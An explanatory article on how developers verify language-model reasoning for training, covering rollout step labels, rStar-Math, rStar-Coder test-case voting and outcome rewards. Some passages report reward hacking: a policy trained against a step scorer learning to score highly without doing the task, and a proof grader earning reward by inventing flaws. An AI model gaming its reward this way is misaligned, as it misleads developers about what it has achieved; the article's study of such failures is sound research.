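# Verifying step-by-step reasoning outside mathematics: test cases, human labels and agreement between language models

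## What counts as a verified chain of reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Given a hard question, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train models on such worked solutions, often ones the same model produced, so they need a way to tell good solutions from bad. In mathematics, they can do much of this by checking the final answer against a known one. For programs and for general or commonsense reasoning, they need a substitute. The main candidates are running test cases, asking people, and having language models check one another.

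### Steps, trajectories and rollouts

Writing out steps became common after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that large models would do so if the prompt contained a few worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The extra text lets the model use more computation on a harder problem. It also lets a checker examine the steps as well as the answer.

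A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the question through every step to the final answer or program. The model that produces it is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever sets the probability of each possible response. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, repeated attempts at the same question yield different trajectories, some right and some wrong. A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given point to a final answer. For example, if a trajectory is cut off after its third step and the policy finishes it eight times, that produces eight rollouts.

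A verifier is anything that labels a trajectory or a step right or wrong. It may be a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer (one that people take to be correct), a person reading the solution, or another language model. An outcome label applies to the final answer or finished program, and a step label applies to a single step.

### What the labels are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose solutions for fine-tuning. Developers sample many trajectories per question, keep those the verifier accepts, and train the policy to reproduce them token by token. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the two best-scoring trajectories per problem from those that ended in the right answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong trajectory, the policy is trained on it as if it were correct. Rejecting a correct trajectory wastes only the computation spent on it,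 unless it was the only correct one for that question. The question then drops out of the training set, which happens mostly to hard questions.

In reinforcement learning the label serves as a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, describe the common recipe: the policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm computes an advantage for each response,

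A = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Wrongly rejecting a solution does more harm here than in fine-tuning, because training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

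Researchers also use step labels to train process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took a language model already tuned for mathematics, replaced the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict step labels. Such a model can rank finished trajectories or guide a search while the policy is still writing. Errors in the labels carry over to the scores the model gives to unlabelled solutions.

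### Three things "verified" can mean

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. The answer is right, but the step is invalid, since the same method would cancel the 3s in 13/39 and give 1/9 instead of 1/3. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the 16/64 example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six ways they found a model reaching right answers through unsound reasoning. In another, the model computes *x* = −5 instead of 5, but its final answer is still right because the question asks for the absolute value of *x*.

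A program that compares final answers would accept the 16/64 trajectory, but a mathematician reading it line by line would reject it. A check on whether the policy tends to reach the right answer from a given step would also accept it, because nearly every rollout from the cancelled fraction will end in 1/4. All three checks are called verification, so a claim that some training data is "verified" means little unless readers know which one the developers ran.

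**The final answer is right.** Checking this takes the least work, but it misses far more errors on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions by twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets are largely olympiad problems.

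Newer models still reach some right answers by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which a small model's right answers had all rested on unsound reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them by flawed reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them by flawed reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader category: right answers reached by guessing, enumeration or numerical search instead of the derivation that the problem was meant to test. Such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. These rates aren't comparable with the ProcessBench figures, because a shortcut need not contain a false step. One example in the paper asks for six consecutive primes with a given product. The model takes the sixth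 root, tests the numbers nearby and finds the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, although the match does prove the answer, because prime factorisation is unique.

The same trend also appears within a single model. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers and gave lower grades on problems the model had rarely solved at the start. Rewarding right answers does not necessarily fix the reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of questions that combine text and images, such rewards raised answer accuracy but not the share of answers that were both right and supported by the steps.

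*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that bad reasoning reaches the right answer more often when a question has fewer options. Many commonsense tests use yes/no questions, where a random guess is correct half the time.

**Each step is valid.** This is what most people would mean by a verified argument, and it takes a lot of expert work to establish. Zheng and colleagues told their experts to mark a step as wrong if it contained a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept, or a missing but necessary condition or justification. The experts marked only the earliest error, because it becomes unclear how to label the steps after it. For example, a step that correctly doubles a wrong value of *x* is valid algebra from a false premise. Three experts read each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed, and all of them had the reference solution.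 Even with these measures, and in mathematics, where the rules of inference are about as settled as they get, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, chiefly because no three experts agreed.

**Each step tends to lead to a right answer.** Here rollouts replace the expert. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the usual estimate,

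*c* = (rollouts from this step that end in the right answer) / (all rollouts from this step).

Zhang and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step and compared several cut-offs for counting a step as correct. The most lenient cut-off, which required only one of the eight rollouts to reach the right answer, worked best.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, this number is a forecast of the policy's success rather than a measure of the step's validity, so a valid step can fail and a worthless one can pass. If the policy finishes correctly only 5% of the time from a valid step in a hard problem, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and about two-thirds of such steps would get the label "wrong". If the policy simply guesses after a worthless step on a yes/no question, at least one of eight independent guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, and nearly every such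 step would pass.

Zhang and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels in mathematics, and found that which labels looked better depended on whether "verified" meant correct steps or a correct final answer. They trained one process reward model on 860,000 solutions with labels from rollouts and another on 264,000 samples with human step labels. The model trained on human labels was better at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 (the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions). When each model had to pick the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counted, the model trained on rollout labels was slightly ahead, at 65.9% to 64.9%.

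### Error rates, and why hard problems give worse labels

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong trajectories or steps that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right ones that it rejects. Both rates depend on how "right" is defined. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "false positive" only for a right answer reached by flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi treat that as one choice of target, since such a trajectory is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning but not an error if the developer wants only the right answer.

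Neither rate tells a developer how many of the accepted trajectories are right, which is what matters when the accepted ones become training data. That also depends on how many attempts were right to begin with. If *p* is the share of right attempts, *a* the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate, then the share of accepted trajectories that are right is

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

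The table applies this to 1,000 attempts and a verifier with both rates at 10%.

| Attempts that are right | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Its approval multiplies the odds that a trajectory is right by (1 − *b*)/*a*, which is nine here. If those odds were very low before approval, they are still low afterward. Labels are therefore least trustworthy on problems the policy seldom solves, which are also the problems where it has the most to learn.

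False positives affect the share of accepted trajectories that are right more than false negatives do. In the 20% row, halving the false-positive rate raises that share from 69% to 82%, while halving the false-negative rate raises it only to 70%. About 14% of rejected trajectories are right in the 60% row, compared with under 3% in the 20% row, so rejections are more reliable on hard problems, while acceptances are less reliable.

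All of this assumes that the two rates are fixed, but real verifiers' rates vary. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen language models judge one another's solutions without a reference answer, in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. As problems got harder, the judging models accepted fewer of the right solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. They rejected more right solutions partly because a judging model tends to work out its own solution and compare the two. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judging model's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in this study rejected 0.6% of right solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. Replacing 10% with 49% in the formula lowers the share in the 20% row from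 69% to 56%.

Verifiers also miss more errors when a stronger model writes the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models contradict themselves openly, while strong ones carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Even if a verifier accepted every right solution, accepting 83% of the wrong ones would raise a pool that was 60% right to only 64%. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, but both trends held when the team repeated the tests with reasoning models and with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

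### The proposal in rStar-Math

A reference answer makes the first kind of check very easy and the rollout kind possible. Guan and colleagues relied on both in January 2025, when they trained small models on solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In their closing discussion, they suggest that the method would work in other domains if there were a way to tell, at the end of a rollout, whether the trajectory reached the desired output. For code, they propose extensive test cases, each an input paired with the output that a correct program must give. For general reasoning, they propose human labels or "mutual verification with another LLM", which treats agreement between separately produced solutions as evidence that they are right. The last idea comes from rStar, a 2024 system by an overlapping team.

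The proposal fills a couple of sentences, and Guan and colleagues tested no part of it. Every experiment in the paper is on mathematics.

Gupta and Joshi ask for an outcome label, so any score for a step would still come from counting rollouts, and each mistake in the outcome labels would carry over to the step scores. Mathematics sets a high standard, since at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept there are right, according to figures Gupta and Joshi take from a study by Huang and colleagues. Outside mathematics, a program can pass a set of test cases and still fail on an input nobody thought to include. Human readers disagree, and they are slow and costly. Two language models may share a misconception, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Measurements are needed to show how often each of these problems occurs and whether the labels that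 remain are good enough to train on.

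## rStar-Math: verified steps when the answer is known

In rStar-Math, Guan and colleagues trained two small models: a policy that writes solutions and a scorer that rates their steps. The first round of training used a larger model's solutions, and later rounds used the policy's own. The team chose models of about 7 billion parameters because the method needs many attempts at every question, which would take too much computation with a large model. But small models often reach right answers through flawed steps, so most of the design is meant to pick good steps out of many poor ones.

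### From a question to scored steps

The method builds a tree for each question using Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs such as AlphaGo used to choose moves. The question is the root, each node below it is one reasoning step, and a path from the root to a final answer is a trajectory. The search repeatedly follows a path down the tree, adds steps until it reaches an answer, and uses the result to update the score of every step on the path. By default, Guan and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per question, with eight candidates for each next step and a maximum depth of 16.

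The policy writes each step as a short explanation in a Python comment, followed by code. A program appends this code to the code from all earlier steps and runs the combined code. If the run fails, the program discards the candidate step.

To choose among the remaining candidates, the search computes a score for each,

UCT = *Q* + *w*√(ln *M* / *N*), where *Q* = *q* / *N*.

Here *N* is the number of rollouts that have passed through the step, *M* is the number that have passed through the previous step, *q* is a running total of results, and *w* is a weight, set to 2. The first term favours steps that have led to good results so far, and the second favours steps the search has rarely tried.

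At the end of a rollout, a program compares the final answer with the reference answer. The result *z* is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and the search adds it to the total of every step on the path. After the *k*th rollout through a step,

*q*ₖ = *q*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ, starting from *q*₀ = 0.

Suppose 16 rollouts pass through a step, and 12 reach the right answer while 4 reach a wrong one. The total is 12 − 4 = 8, so the step's value *Q* is 8/16 = 0.5. Suppose four other rollouts pass through an alternative step, and two of them reach the right answer. The alternative's value is 0, but because it has had fewer visits, its exploration bonus is 1.73, compared with 0.87 for the first step. Its UCT score is therefore 1.73, compared with 1.37 for the first step, so the search tries the alternative next.

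The update rule follows AlphaGo and the team's earlier system rStar, from *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024). The value equals 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, so it is the *Math-Shepherd* estimate rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Unlike in *Math-Shepherd*, the search favours steps that have already done well, so the rollouts aren't independent and the value reflects the success of the policy and the search together.

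Most values are calculated from far fewer than 16 visits. With 16 rollouts and eight candidate first steps, each step gets two visits on average, and a step with a single visit can only have a value of +1 or −1. From the third round on, the total starts at the scorer's prediction instead of zero. If the scorer predicts 0.9 for the step in the example, the value becomes 8.9/16, or about 0.56. The prediction affects the value much more when a step has only one or two visits.

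### Training the scorer on comparisons

The simplest way to train a step scorer is to have it predict these values. Guan and colleagues considered them too imprecise for that, but good enough to tell the best candidates from the worst. For each step, they took the two highest-valued candidates that led to a right answer and the two lowest-valued that led to a wrong one, all continuing from the same earlier steps. This gives four pairs of a better and a worse step. For each pair the training loss is

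−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scorer's outputs for the better and the worse step. Equal outputs cost 0.69, and a lead of 1 for the better step lowers the cost to 0.31. The scorer therefore learns which step to prefer without having to match any particular number, and the team calls it a process preference model.

Final steps need a different rule, because identical reasoning rarely leads to two different answers. For these steps, rStar-Math compared whole trajectories, two correct and two incorrect. Questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed provide no pairs.

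### Four rounds on 747,000 problems

The problems came mainly from two public collections, NuminaMath and MetaMath. To get more competition-level problems, the team had GPT-4 write new ones. GPT-4 often produced unsolvable problems or wrong solutions, so the team had it solve each problem ten times and kept the problem only if at least three solutions agreed.

In each round, the latest models generated solutions. The team then fine-tuned a new policy, always starting from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained a new scorer. The table shows the MATH scores of the models produced in each round, on a 500-question test set where the base model scored 58.8.

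| Round | Model that wrote the solutions | All problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, search with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters) | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | Round 1 policy | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| 3 | Round 2 policy, with scorer | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Round 3 policy, with scorer | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4 | 89.4 |

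Most of the improvement in the last column came from the scorer. When the team kept the round 1 policy and replaced only its scorer with later ones, the MATH score rose from 75.2 to 87.0, which is 2.4 points below the final system.

Round 4 solved more problems partly because the models were better and partly because rStar-Math searched more. It doubled the number of candidates per step and gave unsolved problems another 64 rollouts, or 128 if needed. More attempts produce more valid solutions, but they also give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the reference answer.

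### What the two ablations compare

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. The first ablation in rStar-Math tested the training data. The team fine-tuned the base model on several sets of solutions with the same training recipe and measured the resulting policies without search. Trajectories from the tree search gave a score of 78.4 on MATH. Solutions with right answers, sampled at random from the round 3 policy, gave 72.4. Rejection sampling, in which the team drew 32 solutions and ranked them with an outcome scorer, gave 73.4. NuminaMath's own solutions, written with GPT-4, gave 69.6.

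The five-point lead over rejection sampling may not come only from choosing good steps. Both baselines consisted of code and, like the search data, had two right-answer solutions per problem. But the search also had a step scorer to guide it and up to 128 extra rollouts on hard problems, and Guan and colleagues say the search brought more challenging problems into the training set. The code filter probably explains little of the gap, because a randomly sampled solution usually had to run too in order to produce its answer. A cleaner test would compare the highest-valued trajectories with random right-answer trajectories from the same trees. Guan and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run this test.

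The second ablation kept the final policy and changed the scorer. Search with the preference-trained scorer reached 89.4 on MATH. An outcome scorer, which can only rate finished solutions, reached 82.6 by picking the best of eight samples. Both conditions produced the same number of finished solutions, but the search used much more computation because it examined 32 candidates and ran four rollouts at every step.

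In a third condition, a scorer trained to predict the step values directly, used with the same search, reached 88.2. So 5.6 of the 6.8 points came from the change to step scores and search together, and 1.2 came from training on preferences. The 1.2 points amount to six of 500 questions, but the preference-trained scorer was ahead on all seven test sets, which suggests a small but real advantage.

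The absolute scores are harder to trust than the differences between conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in the same 500-question MATH set. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none from a test set released in May 2025. Many of the MATH questions were evidently in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data. All conditions in the first ablation started from this model, so memorised questions are less likely to explain the differences between their scores.

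### What "verified" covers

Guan and colleagues call their training data "step-by-step verified reasoning trajectories". They checked that each step's code ran and that the trajectory reached the reference answer. They then preferred trajectories whose steps had high values, but none of this establishes that a step is valid.

The examples printed in rStar-Math show how little running the code can prove. One question asks for the smallest positive *a* for which *x*³ + *ax*² + *ax* + 1 = 0 has only real roots. The argument is entirely in Python comments, which the interpreter ignores, and the last line prints 3, so the code would run just as well if the comments were nonsense. The argument also applies the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to products of roots without showing that these products are positive. They are, so the answer is right, but the scorer gave that step 0.9999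 out of 1 even though the missing condition would count as an error under the ProcessBench criteria.

Another example is supposed to prove that if *pt* + *a* is a perfect square for some *t*, then *a*^((*p*−1)/2) − 1 is divisible by the prime *p*. This is false as printed. If *p* = 3, *t* = 2 and *a* = 3, then *pt* + *a* is 9, but *a*^((*p*−1)/2) − 1 is 2, which is not divisible by 3. The statement should require that *p* is odd and does not divide *a*. Guan and colleagues present the trajectory as a correct step-by-step proof, and its code runs and prints that the expression is divisible by *p*. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate for the training data.

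Passing the final result back to every step also gives credit to wrong steps. In a third example, the policy computes the fourth corner of a parallelogram, finds that it breaks a condition in the question, and computes a different corner that works. In a rollout like this, the step with the wrong corner gets +1, like every other step. Its value falls only if other rollouts include it and reach a wrong answer.

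The step values depend entirely on the reference answer. If that answer were wrong, each of the 12 correct endings in the earlier example would score −1. The step's value would drop from 0.5 to −1, or to −0.5 if all four wrong endings happened to match the wrong reference.

After round 4, about 73,000 problems remained unsolved. The team checked 20 by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 75%, would mean about 55,000 wrong answers. A large share of the unsolved problems were synthetic, and their reference answers came from GPT-4. So Guan and colleagues, who suggest using agreement between model solutions for general reasoning, had already used it to help select problems in mathematics.

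The figure of 19 in 20 applies only to unsolved problems and is not an estimate for the whole set. Wrong reference answers collect there because correct solutions can't match them. The check also could not detect problems on which the policy reached the same wrong answer as GPT-4. To reduce the number of wrong reference answers, rStar-Math dropped synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the trajectories matched the reference. This filter would not remove problems on which both models usually make the same mistake.

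### What other fields can reuse

Most of the algorithm needs only a score at the end of each rollout, whatever its source.

| Part of the method | What it needs | Outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Solutions that divide into steps | Carries over, but step boundaries are less clear in prose |
| Running each step | Steps written as code | Fits some programming tasks; most commonsense arguments need another filter or none |
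| Score of +1 or −1 | A reference answer | Needs a replacement wherever no trusted answer exists |
| Passing the score back | Any final score | Carries over, along with every error in that score |
| Preference pairs | Right and wrong attempts at the same question | Carries over, with the same errors |

If test cases replaced known answers, step values would come from the tests that finished programs pass. People could instead label the steps directly, and rollouts would not be needed to value them.

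Some commonsense questions do have reference answers, but lucky guesses on yes/no questions distort these step values too. After a worthless step, at least 12 of 16 independent guesses will be right 3.8% of the time, which gives the step a value of 0.5 or more. With eight worthless candidates, the chance that at least one scores this high is about 27%. Because the method selects the highest-valued candidates, it would tend to pick steps that were followed by lucky guesses.

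### The turn to outcome rewards

In January 2025, the same month as rStar-Math, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used a simpler method. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question and rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, without scoring individual steps. It checked answers to programming problems by running test cases. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

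DeepSeek had also tried step scorers and tree search, and described both under "Unsuccessful Attempts". It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that automatic labels for them may be poor, and that human labels don't scale. Using a trained step scorer as the reward also led to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get high scores without doing the task. Tree search had too many possible continuations to explore. Limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search and improve from round to round.

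This only partly conflicts with the rStar-Math results. DeepSeek found step scorers useful for ranking finished responses and for guiding a search, which is how rStar-Math used its own. DeepSeek's complaint about reward hacking concerns large-scale reinforcement learning, where the policy is trained directly against the scorer for thousands of updates. The two teams did get different results from repeated rounds of search and training, but DeepSeek added that its failures did not show that these methods cannot work.

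Outcome rewards also produced good training data for small models. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from R1, and it solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. The rStar-Math policy solved 26.7% in a single attempt and 53.3% when it searched over 64 trajectories. R1 is a far larger teacher, with 671 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But DeepSeek's result does show that trajectories can be very useful for training without step scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on outcome rewards.

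The Microsoft group behind rStar-Math made the same change within months. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that writes Python as it reasons and reads the output before continuing. They rewarded only correct final answers, not individual steps, because step rewards add complexity, make reward hacking more likely and can hinder exploration early in training.

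The answer-only reward did nothing to discourage failed Python calls, and in trajectories with right answers, the share of calls that failed levelled off at about 10% for one model and 15% for another. To address this, Shang and colleagues sampled 32 trajectories per question and trained on half of them, choosing the wrong ones at random and favouring right ones with fewer failed calls and formatting faults. Failed code now only made a trajectory less likely to be used, whereas in rStar-Math it removed a step outright. This selection raised accuracy and shortened the responses.

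They were also stricter about reference answers. They kept only problems with integer answers, because automatic checkers could fail to recognise that (*a*+*b*)(*b*+*c*)(*c*+*a*) equals (*a*+*c*)(*c*+*b*)(*b*+*a*). For the largest source of problems, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, try each problem 16 times, and dropped the problem if fewer than two attempts matched the reference answer. This removes many problems with wrong reference answers, but also problems that have correct answers but are too hard for Qwen3-32B. The filtering left 42,000 of more than 100,000 problems.

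The trained model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024. Although its reinforcement learning used only mathematics, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. Some reasoning skill can therefore transfer to another field without a verifier for that field. But scores on tool use, instruction following and chat stayed level or fell slightly.

Researchers have since tried to bring back the discarded tree search and step scores. *DeepSearch* (2025) combines the search with outcome-reward training, and *VeriGate* (2026) adds the scores while keeping the final-answer check.

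Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so checking them requires a larger change of method. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a model to predict the grades. That model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaw, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They then used the grading model's scores to reward a model for writing proofs. With extensive search, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, as graded by experts. In the last two rounds of training, repeated model checks replaced the human graders, but the models doing the checking had first learned from expert grades.

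## rStar-Coder: making test cases for problems without a known solution

A program must give the right output for every input its problem allows, so checking one requires many inputs and the correct output for each. Contest websites such as Codeforces have these test cases for their own problems but keep most of them private. The problem statements and accepted solutions are often public, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CodeContests+* that this is true of more than 100,000 problems. For those problems, a developer only has to create inputs, because running an accepted solution on them gives the outputs. A newly written problem has no accepted solution, so the developer also needs another way to get the correct outputs.

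*rStar-Coder* (2025), from the Microsoft group behind rStar-Math, attempts to produce both automatically. It follows the rStar-Math paper's suggestion to use extensive test cases for code. It determines the outputs by agreement between separately written solutions, a method Guan and colleagues had suggested only for general reasoning.

### Inputs from code, outputs from agreement

The team began with 37,754 contest problems, each with at least one reference solution. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each problem with its solution and had it write new problems that require similar skills. This produced 1.57 million problems, some of them unsolvable.

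The team had GPT-4o write two functions for each problem to produce and check test inputs. The generator takes one or more sizes, such as the length of a list, and returns a random input of that size. The validator checks the input against the limits in the problem statement. In one example, the input is a list of up to 100,000 whole numbers between 1 and a billion. The generator fills a list of the requested length, and the validator confirms that the length is right and every number is in range. The team used sizes from 1 to 9 and powers of ten up to 100,000. Small inputs test a program's logic, and large ones also catch programs that are correct but too slow. When GPT-4o wrote inputs directly, most had sizes between 1 and 100 and none exceeded 1,000.

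To get outputs, the team sampled 16 solutions to each problem from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and ran them all on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If enough solutions gave identical outputs on every input, the team accepted both the outputs and those solutions as correct.

"Enough" usually meant 60%, or 10 of 16 solutions. For new problems based on Codeforces problems rated above 1600 for difficulty, the team lowered the threshold to 40%, or 7 of 16, to keep more hard problems. Seven of 16 is not a majority, although the paper describes the method as acceptance by a majority, and two groups of seven solutions with different outputs could both pass. The lower threshold applies to the problems that QwQ-32B most often gets wrong.

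About 24% of the new problems, or 380,560, passed. The paper reports 2.25 million solutions for them, about six per problem. Even the lower threshold requires seven, so the team may have discarded some solutions before counting, or calculated the percentages from fewer than 16 solutions per problem. For training, they kept only the fastest solution to each new problem.

The expert-written problems were easier to handle because they came with reference solutions. The team ran these on the new inputs to get the expected outputs, then kept the QwQ-32B solutions that passed every test. If no solution to a problem passed, they kept all of them in case some of the reasoning was useful. The final set of 580,000 "verified" solutions therefore includes some that failed at least one test.

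### What the 96.8% figure measures

rStar-Coder checked its labelling method on 3,150 inputs from 64 expert-written problems. The output chosen by a vote among QwQ-32B solutions matched the reference solution's output on 96.8% of inputs. When GPT-4o wrote input and output pairs directly, only 12.7% of its outputs were right.

The gap between these figures is weak evidence about voting, because the two methods also differed in other ways. GPT-4o had to write 50 inputs and their outputs in one reply without running any code. The other method used QwQ-32B, ran the programs it wrote to compute the outputs, and chose each output by a vote among several programs' results. Testing a single QwQ-32B program per problem would have shown how much the vote added, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

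The 96.8% is also a rate per input, while a program normally has to pass every test for its problem, so one wrong label is enough to reject every correct program. The 64 problems had about 49 inputs each, and about 101 of the labels were wrong. If those errors were all in three problems, 95% of the problems would have perfect tests. If each label had an independent 3.2% chance of being wrong, only 0.968⁴⁹, or about 20%, would. The true share is probably nearer 95%, because a misunderstanding usually affects many inputs to the same problem. The check may also understate the accuracy of the pipeline's labels, since it took a vote on each input, while the pipeline drops problems on which too few solutions agree across all inputs.

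On the other hand, the 64 expert-written problems were probably easier to label than the synthetic ones from GPT-4o, which may be ambiguous or impossible. QwQ-32B may also have seen published solutions to the expert-written problems during training.

*X-Coder* (2026) offers a more relevant check because it also used synthetic contest problems and voted on the outputs. Its team examined 150 of the tasks by hand and found that 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had correct voted outputs. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without saying what to print, and whose tests expected empty outputs. Solutions that print nothing all agree, whatever their functions do. A simple filter now removes these tests, so the remaining error rate should be much lower. Even so, *X-Coder* warns against treating agreement as proof of correctness.

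### Training results in 2025

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on the 580,000 solutions and tested them on LiveCodeBench, using contest problems published between August 2024 and February 2025. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.4% to 57.3%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 23.3% to 62.5%. QwQ-32B, which wrote the training solutions, scored 63.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.9%.

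The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 16.15% on 12 problems from the 2025 USA Computing Olympiad, with 16 attempts per problem, compared with 15.62% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. The paper presents this as the smaller model beating its teacher, but the difference is one success in 192 attempts (31 versus 30).

Adding the new synthetic problems helped. Training on 603,000 solutions to the expert-written problems alone gave 54.7% on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 points less than training on the full mixture, even though the full mixture was a slightly smaller dataset. But the paper includes no run on the same synthetic problems without the agreement filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

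To test the input generator, the team made two sets of inputs for 150,000 synthetic problems, one with the generator and validator and the other by prompting GPT-4o directly, and applied the same agreement rule to both. The model trained on solutions from the first set scored 44.6%, compared with 42.9% for the second, a modest gain given how much larger the generator's inputs were. The gain was 2.0 points on hard problems and 0.4 on easy ones, as one would expect if larger inputs mainly help to catch slow or subtly wrong programs.

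### When wrong programs agree

The rationale for the agreement rule is that a program can be wrong in many ways, so incorrect programs should produce the same outputs less often than correct ones. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already used this idea to choose among solutions. It had OpenAI's Codex models write both solutions and test cases, grouped the solutions that passed the same tests, and scored each group by multiplying its number of solutions by the number of tests they passed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, picking from the top group raised accuracy from 47.0% to 65.8%. Unlike CodeT, which always picks a solution, rStar-Coder can discard the problem.

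Running many inputs makes accidental agreement very unlikely. If each output is yes or no and two wrong programs have a one-in-two chance of matching on each input, they would match on all 50 with a probability of about one in a quadrillion. A question in words usually has only one answer to compare, so agreement there is much weaker evidence. But this calculation assumes that mistakes on different inputs are independent. Two programs with the same mistake can agree on all 50 inputs, and adding more inputs of the same kind won't make their outputs differ.

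Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) give an example from Codeforces in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. The problem asks for letters to replace the question marks in one string so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. Of the programs GPT-4o wrote, 7% shared one particular correct behaviour and 23% shared one wrong behaviour. In the paper's example of the error, the program fails to move on to the next letter of the second string when it should.

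If 16 solutions followed those probabilities, the wrong group would get the 10 votes required by the 60% rule less than 0.1% of the time, so that rule would nearly always discard the problem. The 40% rule requires only 7 votes, which the wrong group would get about 5% of the time and the correct group about 0.005% of the time. Nearly every time the 40% rule accepted a group, it would be the wrong one. QwQ-32B may do better on this problem than GPT-4o did, but the example shows how much less the lower threshold protects against wrong answers.

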